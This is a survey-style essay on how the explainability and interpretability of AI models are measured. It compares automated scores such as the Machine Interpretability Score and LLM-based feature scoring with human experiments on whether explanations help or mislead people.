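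To improve the network, engineers do need to know about its architecture, parameters and training data, and how these produce its behaviour. Zhou and Danks suspect that many current discussions of intelligibility are only about this kind.

Education is unlikely to remove these differences. Páez observes that a novice in a science can become an expert and master the field's best explanations, whereas nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. Some models are also designed to suit one audience. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model that uses a linear formula with nine inputs to predict whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness. They consider it highly explainable to neuroscientists doing further research, partly because the inputs include activity in brain areas that neuroscientists already study. They separately ask whether physicians can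 decide from the same information to use the model.

An invented comparison shows what this does to a ranking. Suppose a regulator could score two networks from 0 to 1 for each group:

| | Applicants | Loan officers | Engineers | Simple average | Average with applicants counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Second network | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

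The second network scores higher on the simple average but lower if applicants count double. Nothing about the networks determines which average the regulator should use.

Someone who wants a single number could answer that this is why we need a common reference point, since no regulator could compare two banks if every bank chose its own audience. This is a good reply, though a limited one. Nyrup and Robinson compare "explainable" with words like "tall", since a height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner but short for a basketball player. The comparison also supports the case for a single number, because the miner and the basketball player can agree on the 180 centimetres. A measure of explainability that doesn't specify an audience would likewise be very useful if each audience could apply its own standard to it.

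Fidelity is the closest thing we have to a common unit like the centimetre, because an explanation that misdescribes the network can mislead applicants, officers and engineers alike. The distillation score is different because nobody knows how to convert it into a measure of what any of these people would understand. An observer model is another audience with its own abilities, and none of these people belong to it. The need for a common reference point is therefore a reason to choose a standard reader and publish the choice, but it doesn't justify choosing a reader that is not a person.

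Another possibility is to publish one full technical explanation and derive the others from it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of Zhou and Danks's paper, objects that this shuts out people who can't follow the technical details, and that these are often the people most affected. Someone would have to translate the explanation for them, and the regulator would still need to find out whether the translation worked.

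Zhou and Danks think measurement is still possible. They argue that there are only a few major kinds of intelligibility because people's goals fall into a few groups. They also care whether a system gives people what their goals require, which is different from seeming clear to them. A regulator could therefore ask for three numbers instead of one. Policymakers are an audience too, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that they need summaries of a whole system to enforce rules. One number might suit them, provided it predicts something they have to make a decision about.

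### Testing fidelity and usefulness separately

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose testing the algorithm that extracts information about a model separately from the way a system presents that information to people. They would check mainly by computation whether the algorithm's output is correct about the model, and would test the presentation with users in the setting where those users will need it. They compare this to software engineering, where programmers test each component alone, then test the components together, and finally check the whole program against what its users need.

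They point out that a convincing but incorrect explanation can be dangerous, while a correct but ineffective one is wasted effort. A single score can hide the difference. If the bank averaged the two properties, an explanation with a fidelity of 0.5 and a usefulness of 0.9 would tie with one with a fidelity of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.5. It would make more sense to require a minimum fidelity before testing the explanation on loan officers.

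Having both results also helps when a user rejects an explanation. Suppose an officer reads that the network relies on postcodes and finds this absurd. If the explanation fails the fidelity test, she may have received a false account of the network. If it passes, either the network has picked up a misleading pattern or the officer is wrong about what predicts repayment. She would find the explanation absurd in each case, so the bank couldn't identify the problem from a survey alone.

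Sokol and Vogt state this position most fully, but versions of it are common on both sides of the dispute. Herman's two steps are much the same, and Jin and colleagues want a check on truthfulness as well as human studies. Páez asks for simplified models that are as faithful as possible and comprehensible to the intended user, with their limitations disclosed. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists "meaningful" and "accuracy" as separate principles for explanations. Orgad and colleagues call understandability "orthogonal to faithfulness" and would measure both. Agarwal and colleagues are the exception because they propose no test with people.

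The division is not entirely clean, because the fidelity test also depends on the explanation's purpose. Páez's subway map is accurate enough for a passenger but not for an engineer digging a tunnel. The same problem affects the bank's decision tree, which disagrees with the network on 80 of 1,000 applications, giving a fidelity of 0.92. Suppose the network refuses 300 of the 1,000. If all 80 disagreements are among the refusals, the tree matches the network on only 220 of those 300, or 73%. If they are all among the approvals, it matches every refusal. The overall figure doesn't show this difference, which should matter to a bank that has to explain refusals. A program can calculate fidelity for any group of applicants, but someone has to decide which group matters.

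The test with users is also expensive. Sokol and Vogt would skip it when a new algorithm produces a familiar type of explanation, such as what an applicant would have to change to get a loan, because researchers have already tested that type thoroughly with people. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that the results of user studies often don't carry over to a new setting. A format that helped students predict a simple model might not help loan officers with a complicated one. It is safer to skip the other test when the model is its own explanation, as a short decision tree would be if a bank used it to make decisions. The bank would then need only the test with users.

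Researchers have also tried to save money by replacing human participants with language models. Sokol and Vogt doubt that this can produce meaningful results, since every setting has its own users and needs. Researchers can test this doubt by having both language models and people evaluate the same explanations.

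## Automated scores checked against human results

Sokol and Vogt's doubt concerns language models, but the most thoroughly tested substitute for participants is a program that compares pictures. It replaces people in an experiment to find out what a single unit in an image model responds to. A unit is a part of a network that researchers examine on its own, such as a neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image). A unit's activation is how strongly it responds.

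### The two-choice task

In an experiment that Judy Borowski and colleagues devised, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. She then sees two new images, one from each extreme, and picks the one she thinks activates the unit more. The choice is easy if the strongly activating images all contain dogs' ears and one of the new images does too. The unit's human score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

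Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this task to test whether bigger models and training sets had made image models easier to interpret. More than 1,900 people took part, and each of the 767 units was judged by 30 of them. The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, then almost ten years old, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

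The 80% figure is generous because the new images were those in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that produced the most extreme activations. For two models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images. Scores fell sharply even when the images came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and units that people found easy in the first test didn't always stay easy. People's success at recognising a unit's extremes therefore doesn't show that they can predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

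The study cost about $12,000, and testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have cost about twice that. The researchers published the responses so that others could develop a score that needed no participants.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann and colleagues developed one themselves in 2024, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). A program does the two-choice task by measuring how much each new image looks like the examples. It first takes a new image *q* and calculates its average similarity to a set *E* of *K* examples:

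$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

The similarity *f* comes from DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images look. The program then subtracts the image's similarity to the weakly activating examples, *E*⁻, from its similarity to the strongly activating ones, *E*⁺:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

If *q*⁺ is the new image that really activates the unit more, and *q*⁻ is the other, the probability of choosing correctly is

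$$p = \sigma\left(\alpha\left[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, and *α* sets how confident the program is. The unit's MIS is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of new images.

Suppose *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while *q*⁻ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0.2 and −0.1, so the term in square brackets is 0.3. The paper gives *α* as 0.16, and multiplying by it, as in the formula, gives a probability of only 0.51. No unit could score above about 0.65 this way, because similarities lie between −1 and 1. But the researchers report average scores of 0.99 for the easiest units, so their program presumably divides by 0.16, which gives 0.87 in this example.

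To check the score, the researchers compared it with the human results from 2023. Averaged over each model's units, the two had a Pearson correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 that the researchers estimated noise in the human scores would impose. Each human score is based on only 30 answers, so a unit that people get right 80% of the time in the long run will often score anywhere from 73% to 87%.

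The result for individual units is more impressive than the result for averages, because a model's average score seems fairly easy to predict. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with two older similarity models, the averages still matched the human results well, but the scores of individual units matched them less closely.

The researchers also tested predictions made in advance. They calculated the MIS of units that no participant had seen, in GoogLeNet and another model, ResNet-50. They picked 42 units with the highest scores and 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to do the two-choice task on them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. This shows that the MIS can predict new human results. The correlation was 0.85, but picking units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, so this doesn't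 mean that the score did better than before.

Scoring a whole model on one graphics processor takes less than an hour on average. The researchers ran the program on more than 70 million units from 835 models. They estimate that testing those units with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Most of the differences between models came from their least interpretable units.

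The MIS still defines interpretability partly through human judgement. DreamSim's developers tuned it to match people's judgements of which images look alike. Zimmermann and colleagues also chose *α* by fitting the score to the human results for 5% of the tested units, but *α* mainly affects the range of the scores, so the MIS depends on human judgement more through DreamSim. Zimmermann and colleagues call the goal of understanding a network "inherently human-centric". They also warn that developers could optimise models for the MIS and produce networks that score well but remain hard for people to understand.

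### Scoring the examples alone

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, offer measures that don't imitate an experiment. Their clarity score uses only the images that activate a unit strongly. A large general-purpose model, such as one trained on pictures with captions, converts each of the *n* images into a list of numbers, *v*. Clarity is the average similarity between these lists over all pairs of images:

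$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

If a unit has three example images with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 between them, its clarity is 0.7. Another measure, polysemanticity, sorts the examples into two groups and calculates how different the groups are. A unit that responds to both cats and cars would have high polysemanticity.

SemanticLens needs no human input once it is running, but Dreyer and colleagues call its scores measures of "human-interpretability". They also compared the scores with a user study, in which an alternative formula for polysemanticity did worse than theirs.

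Clarity scores are more repeatable than the answers of participants, who get tired and disagree, but the scores may not match what people understand. Dreyer and colleagues expect low clarity for abstract concepts, whose examples can look unrelated at first glance. If a unit responded to celebrations, its examples might include a cake, a crowd and a firework. Some people would see the connection after a moment's thought, but researchers would have to ask them to know that.

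### A shortcut in the human test

Matching human results is only worthwhile if the human test is good. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, from May 2026, points out that participants can succeed at the two-choice task without knowing what a unit responds to. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, and so does one of the new images, participants can pick the other image.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range. These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another model, ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured against the control scores, the ranking reverses, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 more than 26 points above.

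The same shortcut can raise the MIS, because the score rises when the weakly activating new image resembles the weakly activating examples. In the worked example above, a third of the 0.3 came from *q*⁻. The MIS may therefore match the human results closely partly because both share this flaw.

In the 2026 study's own tasks, participants clicked where they expected a unit to respond in a new image and described what the unit stands for. Neither task included a wrong image they could eliminate. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50%, and a click on the strongest spot scored 100%. Both tasks still relied partly on computation, since one program estimated where each unit responded and another compared the descriptions with the images.

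A conventional image classifier, ViT-B, scored 86% on the clicking task. Four foundation models of the same size, trained on broader data or without labels, scored between 71% and 80%. DINOv2 scored lowest, but participants were most confident in their descriptions of its units, so a study that only asked people how well they understood each model would have ranked it first.

The best predictor of the clicking scores was how concentrated a unit's response was in one part of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six models. A program can calculate this concentration without human participants. But six models are too few to justify a new score, and Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship across individual units in 2023 and found nothing reliable.

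### Are more accurate models harder to interpret?

In the 2024 comparison of 835 models, the average MIS tended to fall as accuracy on ImageNet rose, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2026 study found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three image tasks. The studies used quite different methods:

| | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024 | *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026 |
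|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the task | Participants | A program | Participants |
| Number of models | 9 | 835 | 6 |
| Units | Neurons and channels | Neurons and channels | Features from sparse autoencoders |
| Where in the model | Randomly chosen layers | All layers except the first and last | The last layer |
| Task | Two-choice | Two-choice | Clicking and describing |
| Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | None found with photographs as examples | About −0.5 | −0.48 to −0.60, not significant |

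A sparse autoencoder is an added network that represents a layer's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike many neurons, each feature is meant to stand for a single concept. The 2026 study also chose features that mattered to the model's decisions, whereas the 2024 study averaged over every unit.

The 2024 and 2026 results conflict less than they seem to. On ImageNet, the 2026 study's estimates from six models are close to the 2024 figure. But with so few models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the 2026 study could easily have missed a relationship of the size found in 2024. Six models are also too few to support its description of interpretability and performance as "largely orthogonal". The correlations were close to zero on a task of grouping parts of an image into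 objects, so the relationship may also depend on the kind of performance measured.

A correlation of −0.5 across 835 models is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from a systematic error in the score. The researchers had human results for only nine of those models. If the more accurate models use patterns that people would notice but DreamSim doesn't detect, the MIS will understate their interpretability. Testing people on a sample of those models' units would show how large any error is.

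The researchers also tracked a ResNet-50 during training. Its MIS peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the model became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complicated ones. This is plausible, but the evidence again comes from DreamSim. Dreyer and colleagues report what looks like the opposite tendency. In their results, more accurate and wider models have more specialised units that respond to a single concept. A policymaker asking whether more accurate models are less interpretable could reach different conclusions depending on which automated score they used.

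### Language models that explain and score units

For language models, researchers usually score a written explanation of the unit. One language model reads texts that activate the unit and writes an explanation of what they have in common. Another uses the explanation to predict when the unit will be active. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 with a method called simulation, in which GPT-4 predicts the unit's activation on every token (a word or part of a word). The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

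EleutherAI, a research group, later made scoring about 150 times cheaper by using simpler questions and open models, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). In detection, the scoring model only predicts whether a text activates the unit. In fuzzing, it checks whether the highlighted tokens fit the description. The cost matters because researchers now mostly score features from sparse autoencoders, and a single autoencoder typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features.

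These scores test whether a language model can use the explanation, but a person might do better or worse with it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, consider human evaluation the gold standard and compared human and model scores directly. They left out the written explanation so that a bad one could not lower the score of a clear feature. They showed people and the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 five short texts, four of which activated the feature, and asked for the odd one out. On 56 features from a small language model, people were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

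The human scorers were Paulo and Belrose, who know much more about such features than most readers of an explanation would. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

They also tried a score that takes little compute, inspired by the two-choice task, which used a small model to measure how similar the texts were. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. They suspect that the small model responded to the whole text instead of the few words that activated the feature. The MIS succeeds in vision because DreamSim's similarity scores roughly match human perception, but the small model's scores do not seem to match it for text.

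Other comparisons with people are smaller or harder to interpret. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the work of GPT-5-mini on 30 features. Their individual predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. If most predictions were easy, people and the model could agree on nearly all of them and still differ on the few that separate a good explanation from a bad one. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. That test had only 150 examples, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

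Even a score that agrees with people in one test may be too unstable to rank features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the scoring process at a time, such as the collection of texts or the model that wrote the explanations. For simulation scores on a small language model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but for three of the four kinds of score tested, the ten highest-scoring features in one random sample overlapped with those in another about as much as they would by chance. The researchers tested only the scores' consistency and did not compare the scores with human results.

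Scoring models may also be able to use a shortcut. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a website that stores explanations. Neuronpedia had trimmed most of the activating texts so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle. Chen's rule was to answer "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted, regardless of the explanation. It scored 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

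Chen had to reconstruct which tokens Neuronpedia had highlighted. When he placed the uncertain highlights at random, the rule's score fell to 88.0%, and it no longer beat the language models in significantly more than half of the tests. In the few cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, so they may well have used the explanations, but a high score on this kind of test doesn't prove that they did.

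Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score a rule can get without the explanation. He also cut ordinary text at random places, so that a token's position could not help predict its activation. On these texts, one scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true activations when it used the real explanations and at 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. This difference is much better evidence that the explanations contain useful information, at least for a machine.

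Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, object to letting language models both write and grade explanations, because errors can go unnoticed and a low score can mean either that the explanation is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. They compare explanations from three models, using three scores for each, and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. They accept that models can agree because they share the same biases, so a researcher also inspects a small sample of features and labels the failures by hand. A program trained on those labels then labels the rest, which in their case study meant 16,384 features. No one inspects most of the features, but the program's labels are based on human judgements that someone else can check.

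## Experiments on whether explanations help or mislead people

Scores for single units matter mostly to researchers. A loan officer or an applicant is more likely to see an explanation of one decision. Researchers can test such an explanation by asking people for their opinion of it, such as whether loan officers find the bank's decision tree clear. They can also measure how often people using it correctly predict the network's decisions or notice that a decision is wrong. An explanation may help with one of these tasks but not the other.

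Experiments from 2019 to 2021 typically tested highlighted words, rankings of features, or heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model. More recent experiments test explanations that language models write in prose.

### Computed scores and usefulness

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, gave people and a classifier the same explanations. Three methods ranked the pixels in photographs of happy or angry faces by how much they mattered to the classifier. The researchers hid all but the highest-ranked pixels, increasing the visible share of each picture from 5% to 60%. They ran the classifier on these masked pictures and asked 62 participants to name the emotion shown.

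With about 15% of the pixels visible, people did best when a method called guided backpropagation had chosen the pixels and worst when plain gradients had. The classifier's accuracy gave no clear ranking of the methods, and at some levels of masking, plain gradients did best. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that tests without people don't capture what makes an explanation useful to them.

The experiment is weak evidence for this. The classifier was right about only 59% of the unmasked faces, slightly fewer than it would have got right by always answering "happy", so its results on masked faces were likely to be erratic. The participants were also recognising emotions, not predicting the classifier's answers, so a method that always revealed the mouth would have helped them even if the classifier ignored mouths.

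*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people catch an image classifier's mistakes. The 320 participants saw a photograph and the classifier's label and confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. On ImageNet's varied categories, people were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular method, and 76.1% with similar images. On dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, they were right 61.7% of the time without an explanation, 60.6% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 57.2% with similar images.

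These results come from a set of pictures in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong, partly because the researchers had altered some pictures to fool the classifier. When they left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest to match the classifier's ordinary performance, participants' accuracy on ImageNet was 84.8% without an explanation and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. Participants tended to accept more labels when shown most kinds of explanation. This helps when most labels are right, so it may account for some of the difference.

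Nguyen and colleagues then checked three automatic scores that reward a heatmap for covering the object human annotators had marked. The scores' correlations with participants' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and dataset. These scores measure plausibility rather than fidelity, since a classifier can recognise an object partly from its background. The result supports Jin and colleagues' complaint about plausibility scores, but it doesn't show whether fidelity scores would correlate more strongly with accuracy.

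Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did test fidelity, in an experiment with 1,150 participants. People studied pictures along with a classifier's answers, and most of them also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers to new pictures without any heatmaps, because a heatmap can give away the answer without explaining it. If *K* is the number of pictures they studied, the usefulness of an explanation method is

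$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{studied with explanations})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{studied without explanations})}$$

"Correct" means matching the classifier, even when the classifier is wrong. In one task, the researchers had trained the classifier on biased pictures, so that it told huskies from wolves by the background. After studying 15 pictures with Grad-CAM heatmaps, people predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had studied without heatmaps. The ratio is 1.34. (Barez and colleagues would subtract instead, for a utility of 0.21.)

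The benefit depended heavily on the task. Over all stages of training, Grad-CAM scored 1.34 for huskies and wolves but only 1.10 for leaves from two plant families, and the 1.10 was not a statistically significant gain. No method helped significantly when the classifier had to tell apart two species of fox and was wrong half the time.

To score fidelity, the researchers deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. Methods with higher fidelity scores were no more useful to participants, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. The visual similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes was a better predictor of usefulness. If a heatmap shows that the classifier relies on a fox's ears, people still don't know what about the ears matters. The researchers computed this similarity with a program that approximates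 human perception, so like the Machine Interpretability Score, it is a stand-in for people.

Colin and colleagues point out that deletion tests favour explanation methods that remove pixels the same way the test does. The score's poor match with usefulness may therefore mean that the score is a bad measure of fidelity, not that fidelity is unimportant. Either way, a regulator could not use the score in place of a trial with people.

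### Models that people are supposed to be able to follow

Babic and Cohen would use interpretable models instead of after-the-fact explanations. This only works if people can follow those models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people to test whether they can. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had done their best.

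Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with only three hidden neurons. A logistic regression multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The tree appeared as a diagram and the other two models as arithmetic worksheets. Participants worked out each model's yes-or-no output for one input and then for a slightly changed one. Guessing would have been right half the time.

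| | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The order matches the common assumption that trees are easy to follow and neural networks are not, but the scores are low for all three. If everyone who failed to follow the tree guessed, only about 54% of participants followed it on the first question. With the network, people could look back at their earlier calculations when the input changed, yet they did not do significantly better than guessing. The results depend on the diagrams and worksheets as well as the models, so a clearer worksheet might have narrowed the gap between models.

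Friedler and colleagues also tested a score that needs no participants, the number of basic operations a computer performs to run the model on an input. By their count, a path through five questions in one tree takes 17 operations and a path through ten takes 32. As the count rose, people took longer, and their accuracy fell for trees but showed no clear trend for the other models. The count might help a bank choose between two trees, but the experiment gives little reason to use it for comparing a tree with a network.

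### Placebo explanations

People can do well in an experiment for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) controlled for this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* by using placebo explanations, which looked like real ones but contained random numbers.

Their 796 participants compared pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. For each model, they saw a bar chart of the features that supposedly mattered most, and they judged which model would be more accurate on new listings. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and they tested both in New York, so the New York model was always the right choice.

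Some charts showed the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, two kinds of simple model. Others came from SHAP, a method for explaining more complicated models. The table shows how often participants chose correctly.

| Explanation | Models with 19 features | Models with eight more features |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

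The placebo contained no information, but participants also saw each model's error on one example listing, which may explain the placebo's 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that many participants relied on this error despite being warned not to. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of ten comparisons for the smaller set of features and six of ten for the larger set, which closely matches the placebo results.

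Without the placebo, a researcher could have credited SHAP with a gain of almost 20 points, the difference between its 69.5% and the 50% expected from guessing. Compared with the placebo, the gain was about nine points. Even that may overstate SHAP's benefit, because its participants had an easier choice. With the larger set of features, the two models that SHAP explained had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the two ridge models had scores of 0.61 and 0.46.

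Every participant in this experiment saw some kind of chart, so the results can't show whether a random chart was more persuasive than none. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people believe anything that looks like an explanation. It does show that a test of performance needs a control.

Two of the image experiments had similar controls, using heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues made theirs with a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture. On ImageNet, people were right 72.1% of the time with these heatmaps, almost the same as with Grad-CAM. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, people who had studied the foxes with the control heatmaps correctly predicted 48.5% of the classifier's answers by the end of training, compared with 58.8% for people who had seen no heatmaps, so an uninformative explanation may do harm.

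### How quickly people reproduce a model's decisions

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, start from the idea that a person who intuitively understands a model will reproduce its decisions quickly and accurately. They combine speed and accuracy in an information transfer rate:

$$\text{ITR} = \frac{I(Y_H, Y_M)}{t}$$

*Y*_H stands for people's answers, *Y*_M for the model's answers and *t* for the average number of seconds per answer. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one set of answers reveals about the other:

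$$I(Y_H, Y_M) = \sum_{h,m} p(h,m)\log_2\frac{p(h,m)}{p(h)\,p(m)}$$

Schmidt and Biessmann then calculate a second rate, with the true answers in place of the model's, and divide the first by the second to get a trust coefficient:

$$\bar{T} = \frac{\text{ITR}_{\text{model}}}{\text{ITR}_{\text{truth}}}$$

A coefficient above 1 means that people's answers are closer to the model's than to the truth.

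Suppose a woman labels 100 film reviews, half of them positive, and spends five seconds on each. The model is right about 80 of them. She gives the model's answer on 75 of those 80 and on 15 of the 20 it gets wrong, so she agrees with the model on 90 reviews and is right about 80. If the disagreements are spread evenly between positive and negative reviews, her answers share 0.53 bits of information with the model's and 0.28 bits with the correct labels. The rates are 0.106 and 0.056 bits per second, and the trust coefficient, which is the ratio of the two, is about 1.9. Time cancels out of the coefficient because both rates are divided by the same five seconds, although Schmidt and Biessmann say the coefficient reflects how long people take to decide.

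In one experiment, online workers labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Some saw three highlighted words in each review. One method, LIME, chose the words by deleting words from the review at random and recording how the model's prediction changed. The other, COVAR, chose words that tended to occur in reviews that the model labelled the same way.

| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
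| Correct labels | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Seconds per review | 8.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Information transfer rate with the model, in bits per second | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Trust coefficient | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |

COVAR made people faster and more accurate, but also more likely to repeat the model's mistakes. Their results improved overall because the model was right on 87% of reviews, more often than people working alone. "Trust" is an odd name for this effect, since the workers saw only the highlights and never the model's predictions. In a second experiment, on sorting books into nine categories, the trust coefficient stayed below 1 with both methods.

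A high information transfer rate doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. COVAR can highlight a word the model ignores if that word often appears alongside words the model uses. A reader who sees "superb" highlighted can guess the model's answer without learning how the model reached it. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the explanations before the test.

Biessmann and Refiano saw a similar pattern in their experiment with faces. When the classifier was wrong, people tended to give its answer more often with guided backpropagation, the method that helped them most overall. But they also chose "I don't know" less often with that method, so they had more chances to be wrong.

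### Explanations written by language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model. Adding an explanation made them more likely to give the model's answer, which raised their accuracy when that answer was correct and lowered it when it was wrong. When the model gave an explanation without citing sources, people were right 78.2% of the time if its answer was correct and 17.2% if it was wrong.

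*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged a language model's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before giving an answer.

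| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

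Palod and colleagues conclude that traces, summaries and one-sided arguments increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures don't support this. False trust was 47.3% with the answer alone and between 40.9% and 43.9% with every kind of explanation. They attribute the high figure for answers alone to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limitation. People shown one-sided arguments accepted about four percentage points more of the wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

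Participants rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided arguments scored highest, 26.5 points above the traces, yet people's judgements were about equally accurate with both. A different language model had written those arguments afterwards, without access to how the first model had worked.

A rating of "helpful" was not a consistent sign that people were judging the answers well, though the groups were small. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were correct 66.7% of the time. Ratings of arguments showed the opposite pattern. People who found the arguments for and against an answer helpful were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those who did not. For one-sided arguments, the figures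 were 59.6% and 50.0%.

Researchers still use such ratings. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (October 2026) reported that people preferred language models' explanations to highlighted words for identifying fake reviews. On a scale where 0 meant the two were about the same, the average preference was 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust. People also found the language models' explanations more persuasive. These ratings cannot show whether the explanations helped anyone identify more fake reviews.

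A placebo explanation is cheaper to include when the participants are language models, but the results then apply only to language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models made 600 judgements and were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. The differences were not statistically significant.

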